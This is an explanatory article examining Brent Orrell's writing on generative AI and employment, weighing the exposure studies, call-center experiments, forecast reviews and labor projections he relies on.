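# Brent Orrell on generative AI, ChatGPT and the future of jobs

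## Who Brent Orrell is and how studies measure AI's reach into jobs

Brent Orrell is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington, where he works on job training and workforce development. Since 2023 he has written regularly about generative AI and how it will affect people's jobs. Generative AI produces text, images, code or audio, and ChatGPT is the best-known example. According to the Acton Institute, Orrell spent 22 years in the executive and legislative branches, and President George W. Bush nominated him to lead the Employment and Training Administration, which oversees federal job training within the US Department of Labor. He served there as a deputy assistant secretary, according to the department's biography, *Brent R. Orrell*. Earlier he was the first director of the department's center for faith-based and community groups,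 and he wrote its three-year program to help former prisoners find work. His research at AEI still tends to focus on people at the edge of the labor market, including young people, veterans and people with criminal records, according to New America's *Brent Orrell*.

His first AEI report, *STEM Without Fruit*, came out in November 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Orrell argued that enthusiasm for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) was hiding a more basic shortage of noncognitive skills, his usual term for soft skills such as listening, teamwork and dependability, which employers valued above job-specific ones. The John Locke Foundation's *AEI Report Laments STEM Without Fruit* (2018) lists this among his key findings and adds that he saw the problem most in middle-skill jobs, those between manual or service work and senior professional work. THE Journal's *'All-hands-On'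 STEM Approach May be Overkill* (2018) reports his figures that STEM jobs made up 6.2 percent of the workforce in 2015 and that 58 percent of STEM graduates leave the field within a decade. The second figure is weaker support than it looks, because people can leave a field without having failed in it. He wanted to balance technical training with noncognitive skills, and he also wanted better early childhood education and stronger families, where he thought those skills begin. In AEI's *Degrees of Risk* (2025) he wrote that he "could not foresee" generative AI when he made this case. He therefore favored noncognitive skills before there was any evidence about ChatGPT, and later drew similar advice from studies of AI.

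Orrell writes policy commentary, interpreting other people's research in blog posts, op-eds and reports such as the 2024 review of forecasts he wrote with David Veldran. He does not collect the underlying data, so how far to trust his conclusions depends a good deal on what the studies he cites measured. Many of the best-known numbers about AI and jobs come from exposure studies, which are easy to misread.

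### How an exposure study works

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for later studies of it. The team came from OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), the research group OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. The paper examines large language models, the kind of AI system that ChatGPT uses, which learn from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language.

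They started from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks each occupation into tasks. The version they used covers 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. For each task, raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Quality counted as equal if the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The authors concede that the cutoff is "somewhat arbitrary", but they chose it partly because raters could apply it easily.

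Raters then gave each task one of three labels. Unexposed tasks include repairing equipment after an inspection, which is manual work, and anything that needs a lot of in-person contact. Translating a text or summarizing a medium-length document counts as directly exposed, because a worker could do it in half the time with ChatGPT alone. The third label covers tasks, such as searching a company's own records, for which the model alone is not enough but extra software built on top of it would be. The software did not have to exist, as long as raters could easily imagine it.

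Humans and GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, rated the tasks separately. The human raters were the study's authors and people who had experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. Few of them can have known most of the jobs firsthand, which the authors list as a limitation. The humans and GPT-4 chose the same label for individual tasks about two thirds of the time, and their scores for whole occupations were closer.

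Eloundou and colleagues used the labels to calculate three scores for each occupation. The scores differ in how much they count a task that AI can speed up only with added software. The lowest score counts it as zero, the middle as half a task, and the highest as a full task. The researchers use the middle score unless they specify another.

An invented job shows the difference. Suppose a claims clerk at an insurance company has ten tasks of equal weight. A language model alone could halve the time for four of them, added software would be necessary for three, and the last three are out of AI's reach. The clerk's exposure is 4/10, or 0.40, if the software-dependent tasks count for nothing. Counting them as half gives (4 + 1.5)/10, or 0.55, and counting them in full gives 7/10, or 0.70. Nothing about the clerk's work has changed between the three scores, but on two of them more than half of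 the job is exposed and on the other it is not. The same thing happens on a national scale:

| Weight on tasks that need added software | Exposure of the invented clerk | US workers with about half or more of their tasks exposed, from Eloundou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 3% |
| Half | 0.55 | 19% |
| Full | 0.70 | 49% |

The study's two famous results are both based on the middle weight. About 80 percent of US workers are in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent are in occupations with at least 50 percent. The middle weight gives a job with five directly exposed tasks out of ten a score of 0.50, the same as a job in which AI alone can't speed up any task but imagined software could speed up all of them. Those two jobs would probably have very different futures, at least for the first few years.

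Exposure rises with pay and schooling. In the human ratings, the average middle score is 0.47 for occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree and 0.10 for those that require no credential. Survey researchers, writers, interpreters and public relations specialists rank near the top. Neither the humans nor GPT-4 rated any task as exposed in 34 occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and tire repairers.

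### How well the 2023 scores have held up

The raters in 2023 had to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words at a time and knew no facts from the past year unless the user supplied them. Current systems browse the web and use office software for a worker. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) therefore rewrote the labels in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*. Under their labels, a task is directly exposed if a 2026 AI agent with an ordinary browser and workplace programs can halve the time the task takes. They argue that researchers should re-estimate exposure regularly because scores from 2023 still inform policy.

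In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), the same three researchers had AI models rate the tasks again, this time with news reports, research abstracts and descriptions of the workplace. The scores for some office jobs changed greatly. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while court reporters, who work live in a courtroom, dropped from 0.96 to 0.21. Anyone who used the 2023 scores to advise students would now have to rank paralegals as more exposed than court reporters.

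Mouchel and colleagues also tested how the weight given to software-dependent tasks affects the results. Using GPT-4's original labels, they counted the US workers in occupations with a score above 0.5. The total is 5.5 million if these tasks count for nothing, 36.2 million if they count as half and 74.1 million if they count in full. Their new ratings are less sensitive to the weight, but the range is still wide, from 8.6 to 45.0 million in the version they adjusted to match real usage. They call the weight "a choice that no data can settle". That seems right at any single moment, although part of the question is settled over time as companies build the software or fail to.

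The choice of rater also affects exposure scores. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), Yin and colleagues gave the 2023 instructions to three newer AI models. The models agreed on only 57 to 73 percent of the task labels, and their average exposure scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. The paper's own instructions produced much more consistent scores across models. The instability is therefore probably not a flaw in every exposure study, but it is a reason not to rely on the second digit of any study's scores.

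### From exposure to jobs

None of these numbers is a forecast of job losses. Eloundou and colleagues write that they "do not make predictions about the development or adoption timeline" of language models, and they define exposure in a way that deliberately leaves open whether AI helps workers or replaces them. (Orrell and Veldran (2024), in *The Age of Uncertainty—and Opportunity*, nevertheless list the study among "similarly dramatic forecasts".)

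The first gap is adoption. *Labor market impacts*, published in 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, compares the 2023 scores with what people use Claude for at work. In computer and mathematical occupations, the scores imply that AI could speed up 94 percent of tasks. Use of Claude covered 33 percent, by a measure that gives less weight to use that only assists a worker. Authorizing drug refills, for example, scores as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Legal limits, missing software and the need for a human check can slow adoption. Claude's share understates total AI use because people also use other companies' products, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

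The effect on jobs also depends on what an employer does with the time saved. Suppose that each of the claims clerk's tasks takes the same amount of time and that AI exactly halves the time needed for the four directly exposed ones. Each clerk saves a fifth of the working day, so an office with 100 clerks could handle the same number of claims with 80. If it lets the other 20 go, that is displacement, in which workers lose jobs or tasks because a machine now does the work. But all 100 clerks could instead handle a quarter more claims. If the company can win that much extra business, perhaps by charging less, it has no reason to cut anyone. This is augmentation, in which AI makes workers more productive without replacing them. The exposure score is 0.40 in both cases. The outcome depends on how much more of the service customers will buy, which raters can't tell from a list of tasks.

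AI may also create new work. Someone may have to check its decisions, deal with customers who dispute them, or handle kinds of claims that used to cost too much to process. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call this the reinstatement effect, in which a technology creates new tasks that bring back demand for human labor. Optimists about AI rely heavily on this effect, but Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of employment over the previous three decades partly to faster displacement and partly to weaker reinstatement. New tasks don't automatically arrive in the numbers or at the speed that displaced workers need.

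Earlier warnings of this type also give some reason for caution. Anthropic notes that a prominent attempt to measure which jobs companies could move overseas classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable. A decade later, most of those jobs were still growing at a healthy rate. Knowing that a job could be moved had told people little about what would happen to it. AI may turn out differently because it improves from month to month.

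For decades, the usual explanation of which workers lose out to new technology was skill-biased technological change, the theory that technology raises demand for skilled workers and lowers it for less skilled ones. Eloundou and colleagues trace the theory to a 1992 paper by the economists Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy. Later researchers refined it by looking at tasks, and found that routine, repetitive work was most at risk. Both versions support the familiar advice to get more education.

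Exposure scores make that advice less secure, because this time educated workers are more exposed. Occupations that depend on writing and programming score high, while those that depend on science and critical thinking score lower. This does not refute the theory. If AI mostly augments workers, a lawyer who drafts contracts in half the time may become more valuable, and education keeps paying off as before. If it mostly displaces them, a degree protects its holder much less than it used to. Orrell argued in 2018 that employers need character and social skills more than technical credentials. Displacement would strengthen that argument considerably, and augmentation would strengthen it only a little.

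## 2023 to 2024: the first response to ChatGPT and a review of the forecasts

On April 14, 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Orrell discussed how workers could prepare for AI on *Political Economy*, the podcast of his AEI colleague James Pethokoukis. According to the show notes on Ricochet, many workers feared "a fast-changing job market". Two weeks earlier, Orrell (2023) had written for the US Chamber of Commerce, on whose AI commission he sat, that people had exaggerated the "end of work" more than once. He argued that every technology that seemed to threaten work had gone on to create new work and raise incomes. But he did not expect every worker to gain. Some would have to learn new skills in their current jobs and others would have to move to a different sector, and he thought AI would make these changes harder than usual.

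Orrell's fullest argument for calm in 2023 is *The AI Apocalypse Can Wait*, published on August 9 on AEIdeas, AEI's blog. It combines employment figures from the 2010s with studies of people who used AI at work.

### Employment figures from before ChatGPT

The employment figures come partly from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which had found that many high-skilled workers with greater exposure to AI gained employment over the previous decade. Orrell took this as a sign that AI was creating new tasks more than it was eliminating jobs, which is the reinstatement effect. He also cited a study by Stefania Albanesi and colleagues of 16 European countries between 2011 and 2019. It found that greater exposure to AI was associated with more white-collar employment and made little difference to the jobs or wages of less skilled workers.

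These data end three years before ChatGPT. Companies in the 2010s used AI mainly to predict, classify and route, and a system that sorts insurance claims does not threaten the job of the person who writes letters about them. The European result is good evidence that an earlier kind of AI did not shrink office employment, but weak evidence about AI that writes. Albanesi and colleagues also measured employment shares, meaning each group's percentage of all workers. A group's share can rise while its number of jobs stays flat, and highly educated occupations may have grown for reasons unrelated to AI. The title of Andrew Green's OECD chapter on the subject, "No Signs of Slowing Labour Demand (Yet)", is more cautious than Orrell's headline.

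Orrell also cited surveys by the OECD and GitHub. In the OECD's, 63 percent of workers who used AI said it had made their work more enjoyable, while nearly 40 percent were at least moderately worried about losing their job to it within ten years. GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, reported that most Copilot users felt more fulfilled and less frustrated. Surveys of people who use AI at work leave out anyone who has already lost a job to it, so they provide some evidence about job quality but very little about the number of jobs.

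### Call centers and writing tasks

The post's more interesting evidence is about who gains when workers use AI. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The company gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates the ones in ChatGPT. The assistant's developers had trained it further on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. It suggested replies in real time, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", which agents could use, edit or ignore.

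The company could not train everyone at once, so agents got the tool at different times, mostly between fall 2020 and winter 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how each agent's output changed after getting the tool with how output changed over the same months among agents without it. Issues resolved per hour rose by 15 percent on average, and by 30 percent among less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with the tool and two months of experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Managers chose who got the tool first, which could have biased the comparison, but a small randomized pilot gave similar results.

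Orrell had written about this study in *An Unexpected Role for AI in the Workplace*, published in The Bulwark in May 2023, when only the working paper was out. He started from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, the things people know how to do but can't fully explain. Soft skills are largely tacit, which is why training programs struggle to teach them. A tool that learns from the best agents and coaches the weakest might get around that problem, and Orrell called it an "angel on the shoulder". He also suggested that companies should pay royalties to the agents whose chats had trained it.

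One comparison in Orrell's op-ed makes the tool's effect look too large. He gave the working paper's average gain of 14 percent, but he also reported that agents who never had the tool resolved 1.7 issues an hour, while agents who used it resolved 2.5, almost 50 percent more. The agents who later got the tool were already resolving 2.0 an hour without it. After adjusting for experience and differences between agents, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the tool added 0.3 issues per hour.

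The other study, by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was published in *Science* in 2023. They ran an online experiment in which some participants could use ChatGPT for professional writing tasks and others could not. Those with ChatGPT finished faster and wrote better, and weaker writers improved most. Brookings' *Machines of mind* puts the gain at roughly double the speed on many tasks. This is the only study in Orrell's post that tested ChatGPT itself, but it looked at single assignments rather than months in a job.

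Later research supports the pattern that caught Orrell's attention, with one complication. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a large randomized experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, whose agents handle refunds, returns and similar problems by chat. Agents with an AI assistant worked faster and got better ratings from customers, and the weakest agents improved most. But among the best fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues think the tool interrupted routines that already worked well. On average, the assistant had no significant effect on whether customers came back within three days, so some of the gain was in how the service felt. AI can therefore narrow the gap between workers partly by making the best ones worse, whereas Orrell had hoped in August 2023 for a tide "that lifts all workers."

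### From higher productivity to jobs

None of this shows that workers keep their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that their paper is "not designed to shed light on the aggregate employment or wage effects". They had no data on wages or on how many people the company wanted to hire. They think companies might respond to more productive novices by hiring more of them, or by building stronger AI that replaces agents altogether.

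A 15 percent gain means that about 87 agents can resolve what 100 did before. Industry estimates put call center turnover at 60 percent a year, so a company could cut those 13 positions in about three months by not replacing people who leave. This would hurt applicants who never get hired, and a study of the agents already working there could not detect that effect.

Orrell used history to fill this gap. In November 2023 he told Sellgren (2023), host of the podcast *The Great Antidote*, that automation had never reduced the amount of work. Higher productivity makes people richer, richer people buy more, and companies hire to meet the demand. He credited the point to Michael Strain, AEI's head of economics, and saw "no reason why AI is any different". He also expected slow population growth to keep labor scarce. The argument is reasonable for total employment over decades, though it assumes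 that AI will leave people something to do that it can't do more cheaply. It is less reassuring for a particular call-center agent, because new demand may appear years later, in another industry, for people with other skills. Orrell also said that AI would change the kinds of work people do, which is compatible with many people losing their current jobs.

### The review of forecasts

On February 29, 2024, AEI published *The Age of Uncertainty—and Opportunity*, a report Orrell wrote with research assistant David Veldran. Orrell and Veldran reviewed more than a decade of research on AI and jobs and divided it into three periods.

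Between about 2010 and 2016, some of the best-known forecasts were alarming. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation over the next two decades, with low-skilled workers most at risk. From 2016 to 2022, researchers were mostly calmer. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that technology could automate about 9 percent of jobs across developed countries. The World Economic Forum predicted in 2018 that 75 million jobs would disappear by 2022 and 133 million would emerge. Two years later it expected 85 million losses and 97 million new jobs by 2025, reducing its forecast net gain from 58 million to 12 million.

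Generative AI pushed the estimates up again after 2022. The consulting firm McKinsey raised its estimate of the share of working time that technology could automate from half in 2017 to between 60 and 70 percent in 2023. The investment bank Goldman Sachs thought that AI could partly automate two-thirds of jobs, but expected it to assist most workers rather than replace them. Frey and Osborne had worried about drivers, clerks and factory workers, whereas McKinsey now expected the largest effects in jobs that require a master's degree or a PhD. This reversal is probably the review's most useful finding, because it doesn't depend on any single percentage being right. Several research teams had measured high exposure among educated office workers even before ChatGPT.

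Orrell and Veldran contrast the new forecasts with evidence that little had happened so far, and conclude that "the only identified effects have been mildly positive". Their treatment of two studies weakens this conclusion. They count a paper by Albanesi and colleagues as part of the period since 2022 because it came out in 2023, although its data stop in 2019. They also cite a study by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou of freelancers on a large online platform, which did look at what happened after ChatGPT appeared. Orrell and Veldran's summary says that ChatGPT had disproportionately affected the top writers there, and they present this as support for McKinsey's prediction of disruption among the highly skilled. These freelancers are a small part of the labor market, but the study was some of the only direct evidence on the question in early 2024, and it does not fit their conclusion.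 In an April 2024 op-ed for Deseret News, *What a New Report on 10 years of AI Research Reveals*, they went a little further and wrote that businesses were using AI to make up for labor shortages and not to replace workers.

They could also have checked old forecasts against results. The World Economic Forum had forecast 133 million new jobs by 2022. That year had passed by the time their report came out, but they list the forecast without asking whether the jobs had appeared.

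### Why one estimate is 47 percent and another 9 percent

Orrell and Veldran attribute the spread of estimates mainly to the speed of AI development. They also cite delays in adoption, the supply of chips and other hardware, and government regulation. Orrell gave a similar explanation a year later in the American Enterprise Institute's *De-Skilling the Knowledge Economy* (2025), where he called the disagreement "less a matter of poor methodologies" than of limited data and unpredictable technology.

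This explanation does not account for the most striking contrast in the review, between a 2013 estimate and a 2016 estimate about a fifth as large. AI improved between those years, so if its progress explained the difference, the later estimate should have been higher. Slow adoption, scarce chips and regulation affect when companies automate a job, but both studies mainly assessed whether technology could do it.

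The difference in method explains much more. Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, while Arntz and colleagues looked at the tasks that workers within an occupation do. Suppose a job counts as "at risk" if machines could do more than 70 percent of it. Of 100 bookkeepers, 20 do almost nothing but data entry, and machines could do 95 percent of their work. The other 80 also advise clients, and machines could do 65 percent of their work. The average is 71 percent, so a study of whole occupations counts all 100 jobs as at risk, while a study of individual workers counts only 20.

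The lower number isn't automatically the better forecast. An employer could give all the client work to some of the 80 and let the rest go, in which case far more than 20 jobs would disappear. Still, a reader who knows how the researchers counted can see why they disagree, and a reader who hears only that AI is unpredictable can't. Several of the other figures in the review aren't really rival estimates at all, because they count different things:

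| Estimate | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 47% | US jobs at high risk of automation over two decades |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | 9% | Jobs in developed countries that technology of the time could automate |
| McKinsey, 2017 | 3–14% | Workers worldwide who might need to change occupation by 2030 |
| McKinsey, 2023 | 60–70% | Working hours that technology could in theory automate |
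| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | About 67% | US occupations exposed to some automation |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | About 20% | US workers with at least half of their tasks exposed |

Orrell's own use of Goldman Sachs estimates shows how much the choice of measure matters. In March 2023 he cited the bank's estimate that AI could computerize 18 percent of jobs worldwide, and in 2024 he and Veldran cited its figure of two-thirds. The two figures differ only because they count different things. Orrell is right that the forecasters' methods aren't necessarily poor, but his review treats the differences between them as minor.

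His descriptions of the result from Eloundou and colleagues vary in a similar way. In March 2023 Orrell wrote that AI was likely to change half or more of the tasks in nearly a fifth of jobs, which turns a measure of what AI could do into a prediction. In November he told Sellgren that 20 percent of jobs were "potentially mostly or fully automatable". The paper does not support that, because a worker with half of their tasks exposed might save only a quarter of the working day. The 2024 report is much closer to the original, stating that generative AI could affect half or more of the tasks in 20 percent of jobs, but its summary table still lists the result as a "prediction".

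### Advice for workers who can't know what is coming

Orrell and Veldran argue that if nobody can say which skills employers will want, workers should invest in the ones that make it easier to change direction. They illustrate this with a skills "double helix". One strand is technical skills, which people learn in classrooms, laboratories or formal training at work. The other is noncognitive skills, which people pick up gradually by dealing with others. Workers need both strands to learn and to do a job.

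The skills pyramid arranges the same abilities in three layers: noncognitive skills such as resilience, integrity and initiative at the bottom, basic skills such as reading and mathematics in the middle, and industry-specific skills such as welding or coding at the top. A coding course will do little for someone who gives up easily or can't work with others. Orrell had published the pyramid in January 2023, before the review of forecasts gave him a new argument for it.

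They borrow a third image from the economist Nouriel Roubini, who compares skills to investments. People who develop only one skill take the same risk as people who buy only one stock. Someone strong in mathematics should therefore work on communication, and a good communicator should learn more mathematics and technology. This is sound general advice, but diversifying protects an investor only when some stocks hold up while others fall. If AI gets better at coding, writing and analysis in the same few years, learning all three will protect a worker much less than the comparison suggests. Diversifying also leaves less time to master any one skill, and employers often pay most for people who are unusually good at one thing.

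Orrell and Veldran themselves raise the objection that AI is getting better at soft skills too. If it can communicate or show empathy better than people can, it is unclear why people should invest in learning to do so.

They first reply that demand for noncognitive skills has held up. In an IBM survey of executives and workers, 42 percent named time management and the ability to prioritize as most crucial, compared with 28 percent for science and technology skills. But this evidence comes from the years before AI could do much of this work, so it doesn't show whether demand will last. They also point out that noncognitive skills help people form marriages and friendships, which is a good reason to develop them but has no bearing on what employers will pay.

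Their better argument is that these skills support all the others, so they will keep their value for as long as any skill does. This works well for perseverance or the ability to learn, because workers who have to retrain need those however capable the software is. It works less well for skills that workers sell directly, such as a call-center agent's reassuring tone. A skill can also be essential without being well paid. Almost every office job requires reading, but nobody earns more than their colleagues for it, because they can all read.

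The call-center study is awkward for Orrell. The AI learned from the company's best agents how to express empathy and passed the right phrases to everyone else, which he had welcomed in The Bulwark. But if a tool can give a new agent the manner of an experienced one, that manner becomes less scarce, and employers have less reason to pay extra for it. Orrell expected companies to move their best agents to more complex work, as he says banks did with tellers after cash machines arrived. In his favor, the study also found that when the software failed, agents who had used it still did better than they had before they got it, so they had learned something that lasted.

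By May 2024, Orrell was paying more attention to differences among skilled workers. AEIdeas' *Building a High Tech Workforce for the Future* (2024) describes a bidding war for top AI engineers, whose pay regularly reached seven figures, while technology companies had cut almost 90,000 jobs since January. Most of the losses were in support roles such as marketing and human resources, but the post also warns that programmers who are "merely good" may need to retrain as specialists in using AI. This was a less comfortable message for educated workers than the one he had given them the previous summer.

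## The first half of 2025: office work compared with factory work

On February 11, 2025, in *AI and the Future of Work Looks Bright*, Orrell likened AI to the steam engine, electricity and the transistor. He wrote that such technologies change the labor market over decades and create more work than they eliminate. On June 25, the American Enterprise Institute published his report *De-Skilling the Knowledge Economy*, in which he likened AI to the robots and computers that cut factory employment in the 1980s and 1990s.

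His view of the long run hardly changed. In February he already wrote that some workers would need help to change jobs, and in June he still expected AI to make the country richer. His expectations for mid-level workers changed more. In the February op-ed he described "positive trends for both high-skill and middle-skill workers". In June he warned that many mid-level workers were vulnerable to losing their jobs and to de-skilling, by which he means automation taking over activities that people were previously paid to do.

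### February: steam, electricity and the transistor

The op-ed relies on *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024), a paper by three Harvard researchers, Deming, Ong and the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers. They measured how quickly the mix of American jobs has changed since 1880. They sorted occupations into about 20 groups and calculated each group's share of all jobs at the start and end of a decade. Then they added up the changes, counting gains and losses alike, and called the total "churn". Sales jobs, for example, fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment between 2012 and 2022, which adds 1.7 points to churn. Business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, which adds another 1.4.

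By this measure, the years from 1990 to 2017 were the calmest on record, despite the worry about robots. The most turbulent period was 1940 to 1970, when farm work was disappearing and clerical work was growing fast. Deming and colleagues attribute the largest shifts to general-purpose technologies, which slowly spread through the whole economy and change how most work is done. Twenty years after Thomas Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light. Factories took even longer, because owners had to redesign buildings laid out around a steam engine's heavy driveshafts.

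Orrell reports the slow pace accurately, but his claim that these technologies create more jobs than they eliminate goes further than the paper. Churn measures changes in shares of employment, which always add up to 100 percent, so it can't show whether the total number of jobs grew. Deming and colleagues find that growth in professional jobs has fully made up for the decline in blue-collar work since 1970. But they argue that the effect on any one industry depends on whether people want more of its product as they get richer. Farm employment collapsed because farms became far more productive and people could eat only so much. In education and health care, where demand keeps growing with income, Deming and colleagues expect higher productivity to eliminate few jobs. Orrell leaves out this condition, which matters a great deal for the office jobs he turned to in June.

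He also credits the economists with saying there is a "critical window" for workforce policy. The phrase does not appear in the 2024 version of their paper, but Orrell used it himself in his June conclusion.

In the paper's second half, Deming and colleagues reported that churn between 2010 and 2022 was higher than in any period since the 1970s. Retail sales jobs' share of employment fell by a quarter in a decade, and secretaries, typists and similar front-office staff fell from 5.8 percent of all jobs in 1990 to 2.2 percent. Deming and colleagues could not tell how much of the recent change came from the pandemic, and they thought it too early to see any effect of ChatGPT, but they expected routine office work to keep shrinking. They thought AI would raise employers' expectations of managers and analysts before it replaced any of them. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor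 market?* (2025), Deming predicts that in the next recession companies will want a memo in two hours instead of two days.

Orrell mentions the lost retail jobs but also points to new jobs for delivery drivers and warehouse workers. He does not mention the secretaries. The paper he used for reassurance in February therefore already contained much of the material for his June warning.

### June: from the factory to the office

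In June, Orrell argued that some office tasks are repetitive enough for software to copy, and others involve more data than people can comfortably handle. As AI takes over these tasks, employers need fewer people to do them. He sees three outcomes for the workers affected. They can learn the skills for a more demanding job, move to another industry that values what they know, or, in the worst case, accept less skilled work at lower pay.

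He takes this pattern from manufacturing, where some highly skilled workers began supervising and maintaining robots while less skilled ones left for other sectors. If the same happens in offices, the middle of the skill distribution will shrink and both ends will grow a little. He applies the argument to finance, business services, government, and health care and social assistance, which by his count employ about 76 million people.

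Insurance claims are one of Orrell's examples. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025), a paper by economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes how the work is changing. A drone photographs a damaged roof, so nobody has to visit the house. AI can then estimate the payout from the photographs, which used to be the adjuster's job, and summarize the policy documents. People still have to deal with disputed claims, suspected fraud and distressed customers.

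Suppose an insurer with 100 claims workers now needs only 70 to handle the same number of claims. Some of the 70 move up, because more of their work is handling hard cases and checking the software. The other 30 have to look elsewhere. They could move sideways into hospital billing, but Orrell expects AI to reduce billing and scheduling jobs in health care as well. A factory worker who lost a job to a robot could apply to an office that had no robots, but a claims worker may find the same software in every office where their experience counts. That makes the third outcome, lower pay, more likely than one would expect from the factory precedent.

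Extra demand probably won't preserve these jobs either. One insurer can win customers from another by charging less, but cheaper claims handling doesn't increase the number of storms or car accidents that lead to claims. In the terms Deming and colleagues use, demand for claims handling is more like demand for food than demand for health care.

Like Orrell, official forecasters expect a decline. Machovec and colleagues report a projected fall of 4.4 percent in the number of claims adjusters, examiners and investigators between 2023 and 2033. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*, a newer projection that also counts appraisers, projects a loss of 21,800 out of 389,700 jobs by 2035, or about 6 percent. Insurance Business' *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* reports that the occupation will still have around 21,600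 openings a year as people leave. Insurers could therefore reduce their workforce by that much just by hiring fewer beginners.

The same article cites a much faster fall, reported by the job site Glassdoor, of about 21 percent in claims adjusting industry employment in the year to May 2026. Demand for adjusters rises and falls with natural disasters, so a single year does not establish a trend, and Insurance Business' *Insurance keeps losing jobs. AI is only part of the story* cautions against blaming AI for all of the sector's losses. But if even a third of that drop lasts, the official ten-year projection is already out of date.

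Claims work is Orrell's best example. For other jobs he discusses, the official projections point the other way:

| Job Orrell discusses | Closest official category | Projected change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims processors | Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | −4.4%, 2023–33 |
| Financial advisers | Personal financial advisors | +17.1%, 2023–33 |
| Computer coders | Software developers | +17.9%, 2023–33 |
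| Medical schedulers | Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | +4.2%, 2024–34 |

The last figure comes from later projections by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which put growth for software developers at 15.8 percent. For financial advisers, Machovec and colleagues reason that automated advice appeals mostly to younger people with simple finances, while the growing number of older clients prefer a human. Orrell doesn't consider who the customers are. But the bureau's method assumes that technology will progress about as fast as it has in the past, and Machovec and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot capture very rapid change. The projections are therefore good evidence against treating every information job alike, though they are weak evidence that AI will spare any particular one.

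### Developers, social skills and the Brookings estimate

Orrell presents computer coders as an early example of de-skilling. He writes that AI now builds web pages and customer interfaces, leaving the more complex work to experienced programmers. His chart comes from ADP Research's *The rise—and fall—of the software developer* (2024). ADP, a payroll company, tracked more than 75,000 developers and engineers at 6,500 companies and built an index of their employment. By January 2024, the index was lower than six years earlier.

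The timing does not fit Orrell's explanation. Developer employment in the index peaked in November 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. ADP Research singles out three sharp drops, in January 2022, May 2022 and January 2023. The first two came before ChatGPT's release, and the third came barely a month after, too soon for many companies to have reorganized their programming around it. ADP Research describes a pandemic hiring boom followed by layoffs, and mentions AI only as a possible reason. The chart is not evidence for Orrell's view of where programming was heading, though he may well have been right.

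National data don't show the same decline. Deming and colleagues found that STEM jobs grew from 6.5 percent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 percent in 2024, and computer occupations accounted for about 60 percent of that growth. The companies in ADP's data may not be typical, or developers may have moved to employers outside the sample.

Orrell's case for noncognitive skills relies on an earlier paper by Deming. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017) found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labor force between 1980 and 2012. Math-heavy but less social jobs shrank by 3.3 points. Employment and wages grew especially strongly in jobs that required both mathematical and social skills. Orrell concludes that AI will keep the value of social skills high while demand for mathematical skills declines.

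Those data end in 2012. STEM jobs have risen since then, a reversal Deming documented in the paper Orrell had cited in February. The safest reading of both papers still seems to be that a combination of social and technical skill is valuable. Orrell predicts that AI will reduce demand for mathematics, but Deming's historical figures lend this little support. The figures on social jobs, like the IBM survey Orrell had cited in 2024, also predate software that is good at conversation.

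Orrell cites the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, on the scale of the change. In *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work*, Kinder, Briggs and colleagues (2024) estimated that generative AI could disrupt at least half of the tasks of more than 30 percent of workers, and at least a tenth of the tasks of about 85 percent. They used OpenAI's task ratings, the kind of data behind the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, so their estimates do not independently confirm the 2023 results. Like those scores, the estimates do not show whether AI helps workers or replaces them.

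Kinder and colleagues strongly support Orrell on clerical work. Office and administrative jobs are highly exposed to generative AI and include many tasks that it could complete without human oversight. Nearly 19 million Americans hold such jobs, and the overwhelming majority are women. Technology has been eroding these jobs for decades, and the researchers think generative AI could speed that up.

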